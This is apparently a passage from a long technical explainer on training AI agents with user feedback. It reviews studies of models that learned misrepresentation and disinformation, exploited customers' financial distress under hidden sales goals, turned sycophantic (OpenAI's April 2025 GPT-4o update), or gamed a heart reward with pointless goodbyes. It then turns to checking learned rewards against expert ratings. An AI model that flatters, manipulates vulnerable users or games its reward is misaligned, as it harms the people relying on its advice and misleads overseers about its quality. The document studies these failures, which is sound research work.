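Training on paid annotators' ratings may carry less of this risk, because the agent usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its reply. It can learn tricks that work on annotators in general, but cannot adapt them to one person. If a product stores information about each user, the agent can use it to adapt its tricks to that user.

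### Competing for simulated audiences

An agent can also learn to mislead without targeting particular users. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography, or article.

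For each item, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them 20 times, playing a different audience member each time. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the message most of the audience preferred. In a second method, text feedback, they also trained it to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages. GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content.

The table gives results for text feedback. An untrained model competing with itself would win 50% of contests.

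| Task and model | Contests won against untrained model | Content flagged | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
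| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Populist language in campaign statements also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media rose from 1.6% to 1.9% for Qwen and from 1.0% to 1.4% for Llama. Of the ten combinations of model and harm, only Llama's disinformation on social media declined.

The relative increases sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. Qwen's social media disinformation rose by 188.6%, but more than 95% of its posts were still unflagged. Its rate of misrepresentation in sales rose by 39.6%, from about 9 to 13 pitches in 1,024. The paper's abstract also combines figures from different experiments, pairing Llama's 6.3-point gain in sales from ordinary fine-tuning with the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation that came from text feedback.

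The link between winning and misleading is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Qwen misrepresented products more often after training, but its sales barely improved, so the false claims can't have helped much. The disinformation check flagged any number missing from the source, even if the number was correct. One flagged post, however, changed the death toll in a bombing from 78 to 80.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience. The first consisted of short character biographies, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, while the second had only details such as age, education and income. Training again raised win rates. Across models and methods, misrepresentation rose by 18.0% on average and populist language by 19.3%, but election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. The choice of simulated audience therefore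 affected which harms appeared and how strong they were.

Thirty-eight human participants also compared sales pitches that Llama had written before and after text-feedback training. They preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the simulated win rate of 55.9%. Each participant made many comparisons, so the result is less certain than it would be if all 925 choices were independent. The test also measured only which pitch people found more appealing, and real buyers might react differently after discovering a false claim.

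El and Zou's models wrote the same message for everyone and were rewarded according to a majority vote among 20 people, so a message that appealed only to a susceptible few earned little reward. A counselling agent writes to one client at a time and could exploit both the mistakes that most clients make and each client's particular weaknesses.

### Newer models with a hidden sales goal

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) extend this work to newer models in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*. They put a business goal in instructions the customer could not see, rather than training the models on feedback, and tested whether the assistant used a customer's difficulties to pursue that goal. In one case, an airline customer with very little money asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the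 voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

The researchers tested 15 models in 540 everyday situations. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended on its own, then made the other option the goal. Fourteen models pushed that other option, while GPT-6.1-sol did so in at most 2.1% of replies under every instruction. Among the nine open models, the share of replies that pushed it rose from 13.9% without a goal to 54.1% with one, and to 69.3% when the instructions offered points for success.

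Jiang and colleagues also compared customers whose descriptions differed by one sentence, such as whether money was tight. For the open models, a plain goal raised exploitation 10.4 percentage points more when money was tight, and 6.7 points more when the customer was anxious rather than calm. Customers who knew little about the subject were exploited slightly less than those who knew more, and having nobody to talk to made no difference.

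These results partly answer the objection about small, older models, since many newer models will use a customer's distress when given a reason to. They do not show that training on ratings would give them that reason. GPT-6.1-sol's results suggest that developers can build models that resist such instructions.

The study also tested ways to detect exploitation. Models fine-tuned to recognise exploitative replies were 79% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, while language models that were only prompted to judge averaged at most 62%. The judge that Williams and colleagues used as a filter was also only prompted, so a trained detector might have caught more. But the trained detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data, and training against a filter may push a policy towards those cases.

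Users may not notice when an agent gives them bad advice. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment by Sabour and others in which people took advice from GPT-4o advisers with a hidden objective. Their odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. Training on those ratings would have done little to discourage the bad advice.

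## What happened when live products trained on user feedback

Williams and colleagues showed that an agent can learn harmful behaviour from simulated ratings. Companies have since trained agents on ratings from real users. Their reports provide less controlled evidence than the simulations, because companies often change several things at once and publish only part of what they find.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

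On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model's replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". It published a longer account on 2 May.

In that second account, OpenAI says the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had seemed beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs-up signal similarly weakened the influence of the supervisor's score in the watch example.

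Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts. It also did well in A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. But no test required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the experts who chat with each new model said this one felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users who had tried it liked it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

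Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers had built many candidate versions, and that a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores went on to A/B testing, where a version that staff called HH won. Four employees said that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH validated users too readily and did too much to keep them talking.

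Choosing a model this way resembles best-of-N, except that the candidates are whole models instead of single replies. Even if OpenAI had kept thumbs ratings out of training, picking the version users liked best could still have favoured a flattering one.

The two sources differ on how clearly staff had identified the problem. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if those discussions took place outside the formal testing.

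Users complained almost immediately after the update reached everyone. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, which it says reduced much of the harm, and began rolling back the update on Monday. User feedback helped expose the fault as well as cause it. In their complaints, users described what was wrong, which an average of thumbs ratings could not show.

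### How much the thumbs signal explains

OpenAI's explanation is plausible but tentative. The company wrote that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. The rollback removed all the changes together, so it could not show which mattered. Retraining the model without the thumbs signal would have been a more direct test, but neither account describes such a test or gives the signal's weight. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries were more definite. They said that teams had examined the training and found that it gave too much weight to exchanges users liked.

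The new signal was probably not the only cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March. That version was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. In its first account, OpenAI also described thumbs ratings as a normal part of its training, so it is unclear how much of their influence was new.

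OpenAI says that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that it generally does. The agents that Williams and colleagues trained used notes about users to find and exploit susceptible people, but OpenAI does not report that ChatGPT learned to do this.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The withdrawn update cannot explain most of these cases, because it was available for only a few days and the harmful conversations continued through the spring and summer. The cases also do not show how much training on user ratings contributed.

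### Three versions of Meta's chatbot

Meta's study provides a comparison that OpenAI's accounts lack. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on the predicted probability of a heart, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights for helpfulness and safety, both based on annotators' judgements, stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each reward applied to its own set of prompts, and a KL penalty limited drift.

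The researchers then randomly assigned users of Meta's chatbot to one of the versions, and each version received at least a million prompts. They measured helpfulness and safety separately, on fixed sets of prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 replies | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 110 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
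| 0.3 | 128 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger one. The larger gain is well established, but the smaller one is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 19 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may send many.

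Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because only the gaps between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful. A gap of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer the version trained without hearts to the most heavily trained one in about 56% of comparisons. The loss is modest but does not fit the claim in the paper's summary that hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

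The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Replies did not become noticeably longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The version with the largest weight also learned to say goodbye for no reason. When one user kept typing gibberish, it repeatedly wished them a fantastic day and said "bye". In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people often added one at the end of a chat. This is an example of causal Goodhart, since saying "bye" was correlated with hearts but didn't make the conversation better.

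These goodbyes probably explain little of the overall gain in hearts. If a reply with "bye" were still twice as likely as usual to get a heart, the extra goodbyes would add about 2 hearts per 100,000 replies, out of a total gain of 28. The change in tone probably explains more. If a developer removed the goodbyes, the model would still have learned to sound warmer, and the developer would need another way to tell whether it gave better help.

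The most worrying side effect for counselling is that both versions trained on hearts ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often. In one example, a user said the day was going badly. The original model offered sympathy and asked, "What's on your mind?" The reply with the higher predicted chance of a heart offered sympathy, encouragement and a list of resources, but didn't ask a question. A similar reward could disadvantage the exploring reply about the watch, since it ends with a question.

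The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals because users seldom gave them a heart. Removing some of those examples with a safety filter hardly helped.

### What user ratings are good for

Hearts still carried useful information. Han and colleagues used the reward model to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly on hearts, on the same 10,000 prompts. Each version's average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts once that version went live. A developer could therefore use the reward model to predict how users would react to a new version before releasing it.

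Ratings were also associated with continued use. A 10-point higher share of hearts on a person's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the person was still using the chatbot in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These associations don't show that better replies made people stay, since people who already liked the chatbot may have been more likely both to rate it well and to return.

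Negative ratings may be more informative than positive ones. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which makes it worth investigating. The rating does not show what the problem was. Han and colleagues recommend using the heart score to decide on releases only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high.

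### Eleven models and human advice

Meta measured heart reactions but not how its chatbot affected people's judgement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied such effects in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared human advisers with eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral.

The researchers used 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a columnist's reply or a popular reply from Reddit. They also used 2,000 Reddit posts about conflicts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a signature. For the advice requests and statements, a language model judged whether each reply from the tested models affirmed what the user had done or planned to do. For the conflicts, the tested models had to say whether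 the writer was in the wrong.

The paper's best-known result is that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) repeats this wording in *Sycophantic AI tells users they're right 49% more than humans do*, but the underlying differences are in percentage points. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list the results for each model in the paper's preprint, which has the same title. On the advice requests, people affirmed the user in 39% of replies that took a clear position, while the models did so in 77% to 94%, with an average of 87%. The models therefore affirmed users more than twice as often, a difference of 48 percentage points.

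The headline figure of 49 is close to the average for the three sets, which was made up of results of 48, 51 and 47. Only the first result is a straightforward comparison with people. For the Reddit conflicts, the human affirmation rate was 0% because the researchers had chosen only posts whose writers were judged to be in the wrong, so any time a model disagreed with that judgment, it counted as extra affirmation. For the harmful actions, 47% is just the models' own affirmation rate.

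The advice comparison also leaves out replies that took no clear position, which made up 69% of human replies and 57% to 86% of model replies, depending on the model. When those replies are included, people explicitly affirmed the user about 12% of the time and the models between 11% and 40%. Most models still affirmed users more often than people did, but two did so at about the same rate.

These results describe how the models behaved, but not why. Their developers trained them in different ways and did not necessarily use ratings from live users.

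### Discussing a real conflict with a flattering model

Cheng and colleagues then tested the effect of affirmation in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a conflict. They read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong.

In the third, 800 participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers had instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other as unjustified, both in a polite and empathetic tone. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

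After talking to the affirming model, participants rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger with the imagined conflicts: 1.5 to 2.0 points for feeling in the right and 1.0 to 1.5 points for willingness to repair. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read an affirming reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

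In the live conversations, participants also rated the affirming model's replies 9% higher for quality, trusted the model 8–9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. A developer relying on any of these measures would have chosen the affirming model, even though it left people less willing to make amends.

One of the experiments with imagined conflicts tested whether people discount flattery from a machine. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

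However, a counsellor would rarely behave like either model. The experiments compared approval only with disapproval, not with a neutral or exploratory reply. The results show that people prefer being told they are right to being told they are wrong, which is less surprising than a preference for approval over a good question would be. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral condition, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval.

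It is also unclear who was at fault in the real conflicts. The researchers had asked for situations in which either side might have a case, so a participant who became less willing to apologise may sometimes have been right. The imagined conflicts provide better evidence of distorted judgement, since outside readers had judged the person to be at fault, but the participants had no real relationship to lose.

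### Ratings on real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar conflict in ratings from users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might distort someone's beliefs, make value judgements for them or take over personal decisions. One pattern was that Claude wrote complete romantic messages, which users seemed to send unchanged. Some later regretted sending them, saying "it wasn't me".

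Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline.

These conversations are closer to the data a company might train on than a laboratory experiment is, and they support the concern that Williams and colleagues raised about a small group of users. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, or more than 3,000 per million. Not all of these people would reward harmful replies, so the figure is not an estimate of how many users are gameable.

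Other factors could explain the association between risk and approval. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and some may want to hand over a decision. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes scored the riskier reply higher, so replacing user ratings with a broader reward would not necessarily solve the problem.

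### What companies have changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to expert testers' judgement. It promised to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to test some updates with volunteers before release and to explain each update's known limitations. These changes address its earlier decision to put user approval ahead of testers' doubts.

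OpenAI said in its first account that it would revise how it uses feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings. If it measured long-term satisfaction by return visits, the new reward could favour the same behaviour as the old one. Users came back to HH more often, and Cheng and colleagues' participants wanted to return to the model that affirmed them.

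Companies also have a commercial reason to care about return visits. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI told the reporters that return visits show ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

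Human feedback remains important across the industry. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that it "continues to play a central role in post-training", alongside training examples based on written principles. Human feedback here includes paid annotators' judgements as well as users' ratings.

OpenAI has brought in more clinicians. TechBriefly (2025) reports that the company consulted more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT handles sensitive conversations, and OpenAI says that physicians helped write scoring guides for long conversations. The company also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests, according to Dataconomy (2025). In August 2026, it announced work with the American Psychological Association on young people's use of AI (*Working with the American Psychological Association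 on youth mental health and AI*, 2026).

OpenAI reports that this work led to 65% to 80% fewer undesired replies in conversations about subjects such as psychosis, self-harm and emotional reliance (eWeek, *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Better Respond to Mental Health Crises*, 2025). Georgetown Law (2025) argues that the announcement left parents, policymakers and clinicians with unanswered questions. The clinicians' checks also focus on crises, so they might not catch an agent that cheerfully approved of the watch.

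Sycophancy remains a problem in everyday advice even where it is uncommon overall. In a 2026 report quoted by Willison, Anthropic says an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

Results also depend on what a test counts as sycophancy. PCWPlus' Hungarian article *Egy korszak véget ér* (October 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. Sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% in targeted tests, and by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users in early measurements of real use. But when Cheng and colleagues tested both models on personal advice, each affirmed the user in 91% of the replies that took a clear position. On statements about harmful actions, the rate was 67% for GPT-4o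 and 57% for GPT-5.

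## Testing a learned reward against expert judgement

OpenAI released its sycophantic update partly because no required test measured sycophancy. A developer of the counselling agent can look for reward mismatch earlier by checking whether the reward ranks replies as supervisors would. The developer can test the reward on replies that experts have already ranked, compare automatic grades with experts' grades, calculate a distance between two rewards, or optimise against the reward and have experts judge the resulting replies.

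### Picking out the counsellor's reply

*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models for cognitive behavioural therapy. Its 118 cases, each with six sessions, come from the American Psychological Association's website, textbooks and a synthetic dataset called DiaCBT. At nearly 14,000 points in these cases, the reward model receives the latest turns, a summary of the current session and a summary of the earlier ones. It must then rank the reply in the original case above flawed alternatives.

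Ten language models wrote the flawed replies. The researchers began with a review that sorts psychotherapy clients' bad experiences into 21 categories, such as feeling judged, feeling confused or having more problems after therapy. They told the models to build one or more of these into each reply, subtly enough that only an expert would notice. They then removed replies that were unusually long or short, or obviously poor.

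Three licensed practitioners independently checked 200 pairs and chose the original reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them. All three made the same choice in 84% of pairs, and the majority chose the original in 96%. These figures imply that all three preferred the reply written to be flawed in about 4% of pairs. The answer key is therefore good, but a reward model that matched it exactly would still disagree with the practitioners on those pairs.

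The top-ranked reward model, which has 8 billion parameters, chose correctly in 86% of pairs but ranked the original reply above all four flawed ones in only 67% of sets. Some drop is expected, since a model with an independent 86% chance of winning each comparison would win all four only 56% of the time. But the models also ranked differently on the larger sets. DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted to act as a judge, was right in only 78% of pairs but had the best result of any model on the sets, at 73%.

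Harms that build up over time were the hardest to detect. Six leading models averaged 85.8% on pairs where the flaw was the therapist's misbehaviour, such as judging the client, and 79.4% where it was a bad effect of the treatment, such as the client losing hope. The difference nearly disappeared in the larger sets, where accuracy was 65% to 68% for every group of flaws. Approving of the watch probably belongs with the harder flaws, because the damage shows up later.

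A reward model could also do better on PRMB just by recognising a textbook style, because language models wrote all the flawed replies, while many of the correct ones came from textbooks and real cases. In the synthetic cases, even the "expert" reply did not come from a human expert. Each set contains only one correct answer, although the researchers acknowledge that good therapists respond in different ways.

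Zhou and colleagues also tested whether reward models that did well on PRMB made better choices elsewhere. Four small models each generated 16 replies to new prompts, and each reward model selected the reply it scored highest. Reward models that ranked higher on PRMB tended to select replies closer to the original counsellor's, with a rank correlation of 0.70. However, the researchers measured closeness with BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity, and no practitioner judged the selected replies. Rankings on a general-purpose benchmark predicted closeness almost as well, with a correlation of 0.63. The significance levels imply that the researchers tested only about nine reward models, so the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

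### Agreement within a single prompt

A reward model can agree with experts overall and still choose badly between replies to one client. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four replies to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, a level many teams would accept. But choosing the reply it scored highest gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that always choosing the best reply would have given.

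Most of the agreement between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores came from prompts where both were low for every reply or high for every reply. Among replies to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two replies tied in 67% of comparisons. When Landesberg showed GPT-5 two replies side by side instead, the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%, although some of those pairs were deliberately easy. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) similarly reports that judges of AI research agents were less accurate when choosing among several attempts than when comparing two.

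Training compares replies to the same message, so the developer needs the correlation between the judge's scores and the supervisors' scores within each message. A judge could match supervisors well on average by scoring every reply to a client in crisis low and every reply to a client with a minor worry high, yet it might not help in choosing between approval of the watch and exploration.

### Automatic graders and a panel of counsellors

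Experts take a long time to rate sessions, so developers often use a language model instead. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models used as graders with 15 counselling experts, using 18 sessions in Japanese in which language models played both counsellor and client.

In six sessions, GPT-4-turbo played the counsellor with only a brief instruction. In another six, the same model followed a structured prompt that guided it from the client's concern to possible next steps and required two reflections before every question. Claude 3 Opus followed the structured prompt in the rest. The experts did not know which model or prompt was used in each session. They rated each session from 1 to 5 overall and on four qualities adapted from the motivational interviewing fidelity scale. Each automatic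 grader rated every session three times.

All four graders gave higher overall scores than the experts, by between 1.17 and 1.93 points. Higher scores alone would not harm training, which depends only on differences between scores. The order of the scores is more worrying. The table compares the two versions of GPT-4-turbo.

| Rater | Overall, brief instruction | Overall, structured prompt | Partnership, brief instruction | Partnership, structured prompt |
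|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 2.39 | 3.22 | 2.09 | 3.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 | 2.61 | 4.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 | 1.50 | 4.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 | 2.00 | 3.19 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 | 1.94 | 3.83 |

Three of the four graders ranked the two versions in the opposite order from the experts on the overall score, though Claude Opus 4.8 scored them almost equally. Training on GPT-5.5's overall score would have favoured the kind of session the experts liked less. Every grader agreed with the experts' order on partnership. Small differences mean little with six sessions per version, but the pattern suggests asking graders to score specific qualities instead of the session overall.

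The written comments help explain the difference. Experts criticised directive replies and shallow reflection of the client's feelings. In their stated reasons, the graders often credited replies for a respectful tone, an orderly structure and a quick move towards planning.

Some of the graders' scores were highly repeatable but still well above the experts'. The reliability of repeated scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.96, where 1 means that the repeats match perfectly. The simulated clients also seldom resisted, so raters had little chance to judge how well the counsellor handled a client who argued against change, which is an important skill.

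The choice of human raters also matters. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?*, Sim, Lee and Choo (2025) had 12 trained peer supporters, who offer help based on their own experience, talk to a simulated client in distress. Six mental health professionals then reviewed the recordings and repeatedly found missed signs of distress and advice given too early. The study is small, and peer support has its own aims, but a developer who hired peer supporters to grade counselling might reward habits that a clinical supervisor would correct.

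### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters can agree often just because one answer is common. Suppose a supervisor and an automatic grader each decide whether 100 replies meet the criterion "does not encourage an impulsive purchase". Each says yes to 90 replies. Both say yes to 82 and both say no to 2, so they agree on 84%.

That sounds good, but two raters who each said yes to a random 90% would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond this level:

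$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Here κ = (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A grader that said yes to everything would agree with the supervisor 90% of the time and have a kappa of 0. In this example, the grader caught only 2 of the 10 replies that the supervisor failed, and catching those replies is the point of the test.

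Medical researchers often use another measure, macro-F1, for the same purpose. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "no" and "yes". The F1 score for "no" combines how often the grader's "no" is right with the share of the expert's "no" answers that the grader also marks "no". In the example, the F1 scores are 0.20 for "no" and 0.91 for "yes", so macro-F1 is 0.56.

### Physicians' checklists

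HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, grades replies with a checklist for each conversation instead of a general impression. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026). Each criterion carries from −10 points, for a serious error, to 10. OpenAI uses GPT-4.1 to check which criteria a reply meets and add up the points. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 against physicians was 0.709.

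Other teams have checked this result. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found agreement of 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and physicians on 3,000 examples, and 0.681 between one physician and another. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for a smaller open model, Gemma-4-31B, and 0.672 for physicians. A good automatic grader therefore agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does. This is an achievement, but agreement between physicians is not very high.

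Graders with similar overall agreement can reward different things. *MeditronFO* scored OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a different grader from the one OpenAI used. The model's score rose on the full test but fell by 6.4 points on the criteria that physicians had agreed on as a group. *MeditronFO* concludes that no single correction can convert one grader's scores into another's.

The checklists also need testing. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians set the weights by hand, without a formal link to clinical guidelines, so a reply scored as correct may not be the one that the best evidence supports. Having a language model write the checklist can also cause problems. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a gain of about 27% in judges' accuracy when experts' criteria replaced a model's. It also cites evidence that a model gives inflated scores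 when it grades with criteria it wrote.

Newer tests address some of these problems. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases in which clinicians ask the questions and adjusts scores for length. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, had two separate groups of physicians grade replies from 23 model runs. Agreement depended heavily on which model had written the replies. The two groups differed badly on 5% to 7% of cases for the three models with the highest agreement, but on about 28% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. An agreement figure from one model's replies may therefore not hold for another model, or for the same model after training.

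### What to do when experts disagree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, each on whether one reply met one criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases and answered yes 77% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.36.

Differences between individual physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in judgements, so replacing the strictest graders would barely reduce it. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the other 82% depended on the particular case or was random.

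Missing information made more difference. Physicians disagreed in 28% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or left out something relevant, compared with 13% where nothing was uncertain and 13% where medicine had no settled answer. Two supervisors might likewise disagree about the watch because one imagines a client in debt and the other imagines one with a good salary. The developer can settle that by adding the client's finances to the test case, or by asking supervisors only whether the agent should have found out about them. However, missing information explained just 3% of the variation in disagreement among the physicians.

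Some of the remaining disagreement may come from experts being inconsistent with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked at the same borderline biopsy twice agreed with their own first reading 53% of the time. In HealthBench, no physician was asked to judge the same case twice, so we can't tell from its data how common this is. Developers can include a few repeated cases with little extra effort.

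More raters help when the disagreement is random. In 94% of the HealthBench cases only two physicians gave a judgement, so a split left no majority. In the Japanese study, the reliability of one expert's rating was between 0.20 and 0.26 for four of the five scores. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of k ratings from the reliability ρ₁ of one:

$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\rho_1}.$$

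If one expert's rating has a reliability of ρ₁ = 0.25, three experts together give 0.50 and nine give 0.75. For handling a client's arguments against change, the reliability of one rating was only 0.03, so even nine experts would reach only about 0.22. Adding experts would help little there, and the developer would do better to write test sessions in which the client actually argues against change.

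Averaging can also hide real disagreement. One supervisor may want the agent to keep exploring the bad week, while another wants it to suggest waiting until morning. If each gives the other's choice a low score, both replies end up with a middling average that reflects neither supervisor's view. The developer could record the two replies as tied and test the reward on what the panel agrees about, such as both being better than simple approval. If one expert objects that a reply is dangerous, the panel should discuss the objection before the majority outvotes it, because the others may have missed something.

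### Distances between reward functions

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes a distance called EPIC that compares two rewards directly, without training a policy. EPIC removes differences that cannot affect which policy is best, then measures how closely the two resulting rewards correlate.

One such difference is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Φ can be any score for a state, and γ is again the discount per step. If Φ were the client's mood, the agent would gain points as the mood rose and lose them as it fell. Over a long interaction, these gains and losses cancel except for an amount fixed by the starting state. EPIC removes them by replacing each reward R with

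$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where S, A and S′ are randomly drawn states and actions. If ρ is the correlation between C(R₁) and C(R₂) over a sample of transitions, the distance is

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

It is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

For a single reply with no later turns, the first step subtracts the average reward for that prompt. This leaves the differences between replies to the same message, which are also what matter in Landesberg's results. For the watch, the correlation between the client's ratings and the supervisor's scores is 0.56 under the starting model, so the distance is 0.47. Under the policy trained with β = 1, the correlation is −0.91 and the distance is 0.98. The ratings are the same in both calculations, so the change comes only from the mix of sampled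 replies.

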